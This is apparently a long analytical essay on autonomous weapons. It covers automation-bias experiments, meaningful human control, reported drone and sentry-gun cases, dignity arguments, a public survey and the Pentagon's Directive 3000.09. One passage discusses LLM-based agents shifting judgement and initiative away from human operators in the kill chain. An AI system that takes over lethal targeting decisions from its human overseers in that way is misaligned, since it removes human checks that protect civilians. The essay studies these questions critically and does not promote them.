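Better software could also make approval less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people accepted more errors from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the software identify 500 boats correctly is likely to look less carefully at the next one. The software would make fewer mistakes, so the navy might still kill fewer fishermen overall, but the operator would catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

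### What hurry does

Horowitz and Kahn's study cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. People switched more often in the harder trials, but those trials had both a shorter time limit and a picture that completely hid one of the aircraft's features.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, varied only the time available. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants then saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

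People changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second one. The difference was partly sensible, because their first answers were worse after the shorter look. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second one. This suggests that hurry made people accept more of the system's mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two of the system's errors at each speed.

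Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found something similar among experts. They asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. In 7% of the aided assessments, wrong advice led the experts to change an initially correct judgement. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but under it the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

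Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier research is mixed, with people in some experiments relying on automation less when time was short. So there is fairly good evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on a machine, but only weak evidence that it makes them accept more of its errors. None of this work closely matches the situation on a patrol boat. The face-matching study limited how long people could look, not how long they had to decide, and nobody in either study was in danger. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives trained operators a few seconds to approve or refuse a weapon's target in realistic traffic.

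Another of Hua's results could be used to argue for autonomous fire. With the system's help, people got 78.9% of the pairs right, but the system alone would have got 92.3%. People overruled some of its correct answers and often accepted its wrong ones. If a gun's operator and targeting system performed like this, removing the operator would mean fewer mistakes.

That point should worry anyone who thinks that adding a person always makes a weapon safer. But the face-matching score treats both kinds of mistake alike, while a person who approves shots can only prevent shots. The mediocre approver in the first table blocks shots at some real attackers and is still worth having. The researchers also knew how accurate their system was because they had the right answers, whereas navies don't know how accurately software judges whether a small boat is hostile.

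### Facts and morals

Some hope that people will accept a machine's factual judgments but not its moral ones. The software could then identify the craft while the operator still made the moral decision.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested moral advice on 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets worked through command exercises with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with 4 million.

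After making a first choice, the cadets received written advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 with a robot adviser changed their answer (48.8%), as did 10 of the 21 with a human one (47.6%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their first choice.

Cadets with a robot adviser often doubted its moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Cadets with a human adviser could be just as dismissive, but they did not doubt that the person could reason morally. Tossell and colleagues distinguish moral trust (accepting an adviser's values) from epistemic trust (relying on the adviser's knowledge and reasoning). Many cadets did not trust the robot morally, yet its advice swayed them about as often as a person's did.

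The groups were small, so the true rates could still differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice. The advice included a reason, that fewer people would die, so cadets who followed a machine's advice may have been persuaded by the reason rather than deferring to the machine. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that people resist machines on moral questions, but it doesn't show blind obedience either. It also didn't put the cadets under time pressure.

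Even if people did not defer to machines on moral questions, this would not protect the fishermen. In Holbrook's experiments, participants reversed their decisions to kill about as often as they reversed their identifications. The robot only had to persuade them that the civilians were enemies, not that killing civilians was acceptable. An operator with excellent values will still approve an attack on a trawler if they believe it is full of explosives.

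Labeling a boat "hostile", unlike reporting its speed, combines a guess about what the people aboard intend with a decision about how much certainty the label requires. If the software displays only the word, the operator can't see that somebody has already made part of the moral decision by choosing that threshold.

### What meaningful human control requires

Many critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for meaningful human control, which means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to make a real difference to an attack. The term has no agreed definition, and diplomats in Geneva have since moved to other wording. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the idea. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they draw four common requirements for it from earlier reviews. A drone boat whose operator has ten seconds to approve each shot could fail all four.

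| Requirement | How a ten-second approval can fail it |
|---|---|
| Operators have enough training, and clear and reliable information | The screen shows a red symbol but not the camera picture behind it |
| Operators can intervene, with enough time to understand what they see | The operator spends eight seconds finding the right craft on the screen |
| Designers have tested the weapon and made it predictable | They have tested the software, but not how well operators catch its mistakes |
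| People are accountable at every stage, from design to retirement | The operator answers for the shot, but nobody answers for the ten-second limit |

A navy can measure whether approval makes a difference by mixing staged false alarms into exercises, without telling the operators which they are, and counting how many they reject. If they reject hardly any, their approval does not count as control, even if the manual says it does. The navy then has to give them more time, fewer boats or better pictures, or forbid the boat to fire at crewed craft. A practised operator may well do better than the software alone when there are 39 seconds to judge one unknown craft, but this is hard to believe when there are ten craft and less than four seconds for each.

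It might also help to make people think before they receive the machine's advice, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest. Their participants did answer first but still gave way, because they could change their answer afterwards. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining separate judgements from people and software did better than either alone. On the drone boat, the operator could classify the craft from the camera picture without seeing the software's label, and the gun could fire only if both had independently classified it as hostile. This would let some attackers through, since either could miss one. But the operator could no longer just follow the software, and the procedure need not take longer than an ordinary approval.

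### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues think that close supervision is the wrong approach, because it removes the speed for which militaries buy autonomous systems and depends on a link that an enemy can jam. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command, the practice in many Western armed forces of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine then acts by itself within those terms.

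The commander of the drone boat might order it to keep explosive craft away from the supply ship until dawn, stay within two miles of the ship and leave fishing boats alone. The commander would make most of the important choices before the fight, with time to think, and nobody would have to approve each shot. The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the same phrase in 2023 for a related idea, in which commanders write instructions in advance, much as patients do for medical care in case they later can't discuss it. The comparison is imperfect because commanders, unlike patients, are deciding about other people's lives.

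One objection is that this involves a human in name only, because no person judges the particular target. The software may fail to recognise a fishing boat, in which case an order to leave fishing boats alone won't protect the fishermen.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, makes a more general argument for this objection, though she writes about agents built on large language models and not the command proposal. These agents can break a commander's plain-language goal into smaller tasks, choose which sensors to use and reconcile conflicting reports. If a radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a camera gives 38, for example, the agent may infer that both detected the same vehicle. These abilities make the agents useful, but they also shift interpretation and initiative from people to the software. By the time a person sees the result, the software has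 already settled much of what they would have needed to judge. She concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with any requirement of human judgement over lethal force.

Her argument also counts against last-moment approval if the operator sees only the finished picture. But an operator who can open the camera feed has some chance of noticing that the picture is wrong, while under the command proposal there may be nobody checking the feed.

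Hepworth and colleagues could reply that senior commanders have never judged each target. An admiral gives orders to a captain, who gives orders to a gunner, and people still hold the admiral responsible. They also insist that the use of such a weapon always results from a chain of human decisions, so responsibility does not vanish.

This is true of admirals, but in ordinary mission command somebody lower down still looks at the target. The gunner can see that the supposed attackers are waving nets, realise that the admiral would not want them dead, and hold fire. Mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative make it reasonable to let a subordinate decide, but Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that mutual trust does not carry over to machines and that the other two carry over only in some contexts. A chain of responsibility lets the family know whom to blame, but it does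 not put anyone in a position to stop the shot.

A better reply, based on the experiments, is that if hurried operators mostly follow the software, they exercise little real judgement about the particular target, so little is lost by giving it up. Careful limits on where, when and at what the boat may fire could save more fishermen than a person pressing "approve" every four seconds. That seems right where there is truly no time, and captains already use the Phalanx this way against missiles. It doesn't justify dropping approval where an operator has 39 seconds and a camera, since the West Point cadets, who had a guide to check against, resisted most of the bad advice they received. It also doesn't justify orders that depend on the word "hostile", because they leave the hardest judgement to the software.

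## Weapons that select people

The Phalanx and the Patriot fire at missiles and aircraft, and a drone boat's gun would fire at another boat. People die when they are inside the target or near it. Other weapons are designed to target people. Many critics who would tolerate an automatic gun against missiles reject these weapons, even if they never hit a civilian. According to several news reports since 2021, machines have selected and attacked people without anyone's approval, but the evidence is mostly weaker than the headlines suggest.

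### South Korea's border gun

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006 for the demilitarized zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas. It has a machine gun, cameras, heat sensors and software that picks out human figures. It can challenge an intruder through a loudspeaker and listen for a password. Hardly anybody is allowed to walk in the zone, so a human figure there is more suspicious than a fishing boat off Dubai.

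The company has given conflicting accounts of whether the gun can fire by itself. In 2007 one of its engineers told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a person should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine added that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the gun could watch automatically but not fire automatically. The army may have bought a version without the automatic mode, or the company may have become more careful about what it said. No public record appears to show that the gun has killed anyone.

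Even in the demilitarized zone, a person may not be an enemy. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier who wanted to defect crossed the border fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks. A sentry gun would have detected a man coming from the north in the dark who did not know the password, but not his intention to defect.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous case comes from Libya, where the government in Tripoli drove back the forces of commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020 with Turkish help. The Turkish equipment included the Kargu-2, a small explosive drone that attacks by flying into its target.

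The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) used two sentences to describe how the weapon attacked. It wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops and attacked them remotely, and it gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

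That wording leaves a good deal unproved. The "or" means that drones with human pilots may have made any or all of the attacks. The second sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, not what they did on a given day. A homing missile also needs no data link once someone has launched it at a chosen target. "Find" implies that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself, but the panel does not explain how it knew this, and its annex on the drone is only an infographic. The panel mentions "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but seems to mean Haftar's anti-aircraft missile systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, also notes that the panel does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

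The panel had no particular need to settle the matter, because it was investigating breaches of an arms embargo and only had to show that the drone had reached Libya.

The manufacturer, STM, has given conflicting accounts of what the Kargu-2 can do. According to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, STM described the drone as using machine learning to select and engage targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that after the panel's report came out, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously. STM had a commercial reason to advertise the capability and a diplomatic reason to deny it. KPBS (2021) describes the drone as able to operate both autonomously and manually. If that is right, examining a wreck would not show which mode the crew had used.

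### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

A person chooses the target for most self-guiding attack drones in Ukraine. An operator flies the drone by video link and marks a target on the screen. If jamming then cuts the link, software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers the drone into it.

Still, nobody can call the drone back. At 100 km/h it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time a soldier could drop his rifle and raise his hands, or the software could lose him behind a tree and lock onto the man beside him, and the operator's approval would not cover the attack in either case.

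When a drone loses its link and then searches for a target, nobody has approved that target. A Ukrainian test in 2024 may have involved drones that did this. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine sent ten small drones to the front in a "Terminator mode", and quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, adds that they lost contact with their operator after reaching the area and then searched for targets. It reports that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers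 were later found there.

This account is more direct than anything about Libya, because someone in the industry says outright what the machines did. But he makes drones for a living and was talking to reporters at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Wrecks and bodies near a town under constant attack do not show which weapon caused them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, treats the claim as unconfirmed, which seems right.

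If the account is true, the software did less of the choosing than the word "autonomous" suggests, because whoever drew the boundary had already chosen everyone inside it as a target. That could be lawful only if they were all enemy fighters who were still able to fight, and none were wounded or trying to surrender.

The best physical evidence comes from a small winged Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 it flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall, and killed three civilians with its debris. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted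 object-recognition software inside the wreck. Ukraine is a party to the war, but code that other experts can read is much better evidence than two sentences in a UN report. The software had probably selected an object rather than the three people who died, since the drone was apparently heading for the petrol station.

By the autumn of 2026 the techniques were spreading. According to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, so even a small share of self-guiding attacks would be a large number. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes growing use of AI-guided drones, against which jamming may be losing its effect. It is less clear how far the operator has disappeared. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded in September that AI could not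 yet fully replace the operator, while the headline of Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) announced in October drones that find and hit targets "already without an operator". The latter also quotes someone who is delighted that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see. Much as the Tornado's attackers trusted a symbol, an operator who approves an attack on something they cannot see is trusting the software.

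Software has probably picked targets in Ukraine without human approval, and it is quite possible that some of those targets were people. Nobody has published the records, such as a drone's video together with a log of its commands, that would show whether software picked the target in any particular death.

### Killed as a pattern

Some critics would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. They think a drone that killed only enemy soldiers, all of them lawful targets, and harmed nobody else would still wrong those soldiers. Advocates who expect machines to make fewer fatal mistakes than people can use that claim to respond to the cases of the defector and the petrol station, but it doesn't address this objection.

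Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no degree of technical skill can make it right. He later developed this into an argument about dignity, in which the weapon processes a person only as data that fits a pattern, and the person has nobody to appeal to. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had argued in 2012 that a life may be taken only after a human has considered the case. He compared this with a court, where we would not accept even a correct verdict if no judge or juror had thought about it.

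Put as steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Killing someone is compatible with their dignity only if the killer treats their life as something that counts.
2. To treat it that way, somebody must consider whether this person should die.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, nobody considers that person.

Therefore such a killing violates the person's dignity, even if he is an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

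An obvious reply to the dignity objection is that much of the killing in war already happens without anyone considering the person killed. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and never learns whom it hit. A frightened soldier shoots at movement in the dark without thinking about who is there. Few people think every death by shellfire involves a violation of dignity in addition to the death itself.

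Mines are the least helpful example for defenders of autonomous weapons, because about 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines, the kind that people set off. They did so mainly because these mines harm civilians, often years after a war, but critics can readily say that mines are also wrong for the reason Heyns gives.

A better example is the frightened soldier who fires without considering the person he kills. Critics answer that he could have weighed that person's life and failed to, whereas software cannot weigh it at all. The difference is real, but it is hard to see how it matters to the victim, who is dead and went unconsidered either way. It matters more to potential victims as a group, because some soldiers do stop and think. George Orwell, fighting in Spain in the 1930s, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was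 a lawful target, but Orwell had come to see him as somebody like himself rather than as a Fascist.

Wood and Rebera point out, with this kind of case in mind, that a targeting system may identify enemy soldiers correctly and still miss the reasons for not attacking them. They doubt that anyone could train software on all such reasons. Current AI models can describe a picture of a half-dressed man well enough, so recognition may no longer be the main obstacle. But a navy or army would have to want its weapons to spare him, and it is difficult to imagine an officer writing that rule. This kind of mercy has mostly come from individuals at the scene, so it disappears when nobody is there. Some of the same individuals also shoot prisoners out of anger, which software would not do, and nobody knows whether such killings are more common than acts of mercy.

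Artillery is the hardest case for the argument from dignity. If a gunner who fires at a map reference respects his victims' dignity, it can only be because somebody considered who was probably there and whether it was worth killing them. A commander can consider the same things before switching on an autonomous weapon. Critics can reply that shells land within a minute or so on a place the commander had in mind, while a drone may strike hours later in circumstances nobody imagined. This seems right, but it makes the difference between the two weapons one of degree rather than kind. An autonomous weapon would be much worse than a shell if it searched a whole coast for a month, but no worse if it searched one trench for one minute.

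Defenders can also dispute the first step by arguing that a person's only claim is not to be killed wrongly, which means without need, with cruelty, or when he is not a threat. If the drone meets these conditions, he has no further complaint about how it reached its decision. Asaro's comparison with a court is the natural reply, since a guilty defendant does seem to have a complaint if a coin toss convicts him. But a court judges what one person has done, while soldiers in war get no hearing and may be killed by the other side because they are soldiers, whatever they are like or have done. The comparison fits a peacetime patrol much better. There, only what the particular people in a boat are doing can justify firing on them, so they can reasonably expect somebody to look at what they are doing.

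Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of these weapons, concluded in 2019 that they can violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and other ways of dying do too. She advised opponents not to rest their case on dignity alone. That looks like good advice, particularly if machines turn out to make fewer mistakes. Suppose a navy's boats kill ten fishermen a year when a person approves each shot, and eight when the software fires alone. A strict dignity rule would require the first arrangement, and two more fishermen would die each year so that a person would consider each decision to kill an attacker. Heyns would have to accept those extra deaths, which seems hard to justify to the fishermen.

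However, the argument does not have to be that strong, because even a modest reason is enough to require human approval if doing so causes no extra deaths. An operator with 39 seconds and a camera can consider the people in the boat with very little downside.

### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument that focuses on the killer rather than the victim. They imagine a racist who has always wanted to murder people of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war with them for a just cause, so he enlists. He kills only lawful targets and obeys every order. Most people feel that something is wrong with his killings, though an admirable soldier might have fired the same shots. Purves and his colleagues think the difference lies in his reasons. In their view, a killer acts justly only if he or she is motivated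 by the facts that justify the killing, such as the fact that the enemy is about to attack innocent people.

One objection to weapons that select people is that software cannot kill for the right reasons. It does not hate anyone, but it is not moved by the threat to innocent people either, since its output depends on measurements. On this view, its killings would always be deficient in at least one respect, even if it chose the same targets as the best human soldier. Proponents of the objection compare the software to a soldier who feels nothing about killing, whom many of us would also be reluctant to send into combat.

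One reply is that the racist soldier has a bad character but does not act wrongly. We would keep him out of the army because he may well start killing prisoners, and because we dislike what he enjoys. But if he never broke a rule, the people he killed had no more grounds for complaint than if one of his comrades had killed them. Most of those comrades were not acting for noble reasons either. A conscript may fire because his sergeant told him to, or because everyone else is firing. Purves and his colleagues can accept that these killings are deficient too, since they claim only that the deficiency has some moral weight, but a deficiency that common cannot be a strong reason to forbid a weapon.

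A more serious reply is that only the commander's reasons matter, not the software's. When someone shoots a person with a rifle, the reasons for the shooting are the shooter's. If a drone boat is likewise a tool, the reason that matters is the commander's reason for switching it on, and keeping explosive craft away from a supply ship is a good one.

The best answer is that the officer's reason for switching on the boat may not apply to the person it kills. A soldier with a rifle fires at a man because that man is attacking. The officer switched the boat on hours before the other craft appeared, because attackers might come, and has no belief about the people aboard that craft. If they are attackers, the officer's reason applies to them and the shot does what the officer wanted, so it is not obvious what is missing, but if they are fishermen, they are killed without anyone ever having had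 a reason that applied to them.

Much of the argument from right reasons thus depends on the possibility of mistakes, which its proponents had set aside. The remaining case is one in which the software classifies the target correctly but there is a reason not to fire that nobody foresaw. The attackers may have lost their nerve and stopped, or one of them may be trying to push the helmsman away from the wheel. The officer would have cared about this, but the officer is not watching, and the software responds to it only if a designer has thought of it. Like the argument from dignity, this supports having someone look at the target when there is time. It gives almost no reason to wait for approval before shooting down a missile.

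### Are the people aboard selected?

Both arguments concern weapons that select people, so a navy could reply that its drone boat selects only vessels. The crew's deaths would then be a side effect that the navy foresees but does not intend.

Philosophers have long distinguished harm that someone intends from harm that they only foresee. A common test is whether the plan would still succeed if the victims survived. A pilot who bombs an arms factory does not need the people next door to die, but one who bombs a town to frighten a government needs the townspeople to die. Another question is whether the weapon responds to the features of an object or the behaviour of a person.

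| Target | What the software responds to | Would the attack succeed if everyone survived? |
|---|---|---|
| An explosive boat with nobody aboard | The boat's course and shape | Yes |
| A large enemy warship | The ship's size, shape and radar signals | Yes, if the ship can no longer fight |
| A speedboat with three people aboard | Its course, but also whether the people react to warnings | Yes, if the gun only has to stop the engine |
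| A person at a border fence | A human figure | Usually not |

The attacker of a warship wants to put the ship out of action. They foresee harm to the crew but do not aim at it, so they have no reason to shoot at sailors in the water once the ship is disabled.

The speedboat is a harder case because the two questions have different answers. The navy wants the boat to stop, and would be content if everyone aboard lived. But the boat is hostile because of what the people in it intend to do. When the software counts silence after a warning as a sign of attack, it is interpreting people's conduct, of which the boat's course is only the visible part. If the gun then fires until the boat stops, the boat may stop because the helmsman is dead, in which case his death is how the plan succeeded.

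Whether a weapon targets people or objects depends partly on its design. For years, US Coast Guard marksmen in helicopters have stopped smugglers' speedboats by shooting out the engines. A gun that aimed at the outboard motors and stopped firing as soon as the boat lost speed would come much closer to attacking an object, and its mistakes would kill fewer people. It would still kill some, because the crew of a small open boat sit a metre or two from the motors. A navy that aims at the middle of the hull cannot say in good faith that it regards the people aboard as incidental.

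The word "foreseen" also sounds more reassuring than it should. Naval law leaves the people aboard a lawful target out of the proportionality assessment. When software classes a boat as hostile, its crew are therefore neither selected as people nor weighed as bystanders. Nobody considers their lives at any point, which is exactly what Heyns objects to, and calling them part of a boat does not seem to answer his objection.

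Letting software attack a frigate with 200 sailors aboard is easier to justify than letting it shoot one man at a fence, because in wartime the frigate is a lawful target whatever its crew are doing, and software is far less likely to mistake it for something else. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects would be an odd reason to treat the two cases differently. So whether anyone has thought about the people who will die seems to matter more than whether they or their vessel triggered the gun. An officer who orders an attack on a known frigate has presumably thought about its crew, but nobody has thought about the three people in an unidentified speedboat that turns up at night. A small boat with people in it should therefore count ethically as a human target. A rule such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people would protect few fishermen if it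 counted their boat as an object.

### What people in nine countries think

Critics often say the public shares their unease. *Beyond Killer Robots* tests this with a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, which it dates to January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In every country, the lowest average rating went to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

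| Country | System destroys enemy units by itself | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI analyses satellite images | Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.45 | 5.08 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.80 | 5.33 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.58 | 5.04 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.83 | 5.22 | 6.05 |
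| France | 4.42 | 4.93 | 5.39 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 4.93 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.12 | 5.30 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.40 | 5.50 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.28 | 5.40 | 5.71 |

Even the least supported use was not generally rejected. Only its British average is below 4, the middle of the scale from 1 to 7 (the paper mistakenly gives 3.5). The drop in support from AI that suggests attacks to AI that carries them out is also fairly small, ranging from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. The averages leave out everyone who gave no rating, about a tenth of the sample in China and Taiwan and a third in France.

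The last column is puzzling because respondents in all nine countries agreed, mostly very strongly, that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, yet in eight of them the average respondent found a system that does so slightly more appropriate than not. The wording probably explains part of this. The item describes a defensive system that destroys "units", so people may have pictured something like a Phalanx rather than a drone looking for soldiers. The researchers expect that people would have opposed the system more firmly on moral principle if the question had been about attacking. It is also easier to agree with a principle on its own than to keep to it when the example is the defence of one's own country.

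For the fully autonomous system, people's belief that AI benefits society predicted their answers about four times as strongly as their opposition on principle to autonomous weapons. People who thought AI more dangerous were slightly more in favour of the system, perhaps because they expected an enemy to have one. If someone approves of an autonomous weapon largely because they expect good things from AI in general, their approval is weak evidence that the weapon is morally acceptable. Disapproval based on a dislike of AI is likewise weak evidence against it.

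No poll could show that such weapons are wrong, since majorities have approved of terrible things. But widespread unease, especially in countries as different as Finland and China, is some reason to look for a principle behind it, and the arguments from dignity and from right reasons are attempts to supply one. Public unease also matters politically, because a navy acts in the name of its citizens and its sailors have to be willing to switch the weapon on. The survey results indicate that governments have more political freedom than campaigners suggest, at least for defensive systems.

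The survey is less informative about the people such a weapon might kill. The sample included nobody from Ukraine or Russia, where people live with these drones, and the question placed respondents on the side that owns the weapon. The researchers did not ask how appropriate the system would seem to someone within its range, such as a person in a small boat with no radio.

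## What the rules allow

People in all nine countries surveyed agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but no treaty yet requires that control. States accept that the law of war covers autonomous weapons, but almost no binding rules deal specifically with them, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The most important documents at present are a Pentagon directive, a draft law from a US Senate committee, and a text that diplomats agreed in Geneva in September 2026. They are easiest to compare when applied to the same three weapons: a gun, such as the Phalanx, that defends a crewed ship from missiles; a drone boat that fires on a craft it has classified as hostile; and a drone that searches an area for people and attacks them.

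### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American military has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

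The policy does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's article on the 2012 version, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the required human judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Somebody must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A captain who puts the Phalanx in automatic mode during a missile attack has therefore exercised human judgement, and an officer who sends out a drone boat for the night may have done so too.

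The Red Cross and American policy both treat activation as the decisive moment. The Red Cross concludes that whoever activates the weapon must be sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, while American policy uses that early decision to explain why nobody has to approve the later strikes. They disagree about how much an officer can know at activation about the boats the weapon will encounter hours later.

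The directive does limit what can happen after activation. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The people responsible for it must be able to audit and explain its technology to an appropriate degree, which could be hard if a boat uses a large neural network to classify vessels.

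"Appropriate" is still a vague word. An operator with ten seconds and a red symbol might or might not be exercising an appropriate level of judgement. Defenders of the wording can reply that any fixed level would be worse. Requiring approval for every shot would make the Phalanx useless in the last five seconds, but a rule loose enough for the Phalanx would be dangerous near a fishing fleet. That seems right, but a flexible standard protects people only if somebody applies it carefully to each weapon. The Pentagon assigns this to a panel of senior officials, but the panel doesn't review every weapon.

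### Which weapons skip the senior review

Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. A drone boat approved for the open ocean might need another review before patrolling off Dubai.

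The 2023 directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets under an operator's supervision, for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations with personnel or platforms with people aboard;
- autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets under an operator's supervision to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous;
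- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel targets.

Exempt weapons skip only the senior panel's review. They still have to pass legal review, testing and the usual purchasing approvals, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

A gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles clearly qualifies. A drone that hunts people does not, because people are not materiel, but the military could still field one if the senior officials approved it twice and it met the other requirements. The drone boat could qualify if it is guarding the anchored supply ship, because it would then contribute to what the directive calls "networked defense" of a platform with people aboard. If it is only defending itself, it could use the exemption for uncrewed vessels.

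The Pentagon added the exemption for uncrewed vessels in 2023. The 2012 rules permitted supervised autonomous defence only for manned installations and platforms, and did not allow it to select humans as targets. Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, a four-legged robot.

The newer exemption is also worded more loosely than the one for crewed ships. It does not mention local defence or require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. On paper, the Pentagon has given a wider exemption to an uncrewed boat than to a destroyer with 300 sailors. This is hard to justify ethically, because if an empty boat doesn't fire, only equipment is lost. There may be a practical reason, since a navy with hundreds of cheap boats can't ask three senior officials to review every new gun. But the officials could review each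 type of boat once, which is a modest burden when the weapon may kill people to protect an empty boat.

The rule on lost communications changed too. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could not select new targets by itself after losing its link. The policy section of the 2023 version doesn't include this restriction. A boat that fires without human approval after losing contact probably still needs senior review, because it has an autonomous mode. The exemptions for supervised weapons don't fit it, since nobody is supervising it once contact is lost.

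It is hard to tell how officials apply these rules. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or perhaps the exemptions covered everything anyone wanted to build. In August 2023 an official said that the process had started but that the details were classified. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department still shares little information. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers, which let a weapon go ahead without review.

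### Does a speedboat with people in it count as materiel?

Much depends on the word "materiel". The directive's policy section uses it without explaining whether a boat stops being materiel when people are aboard.

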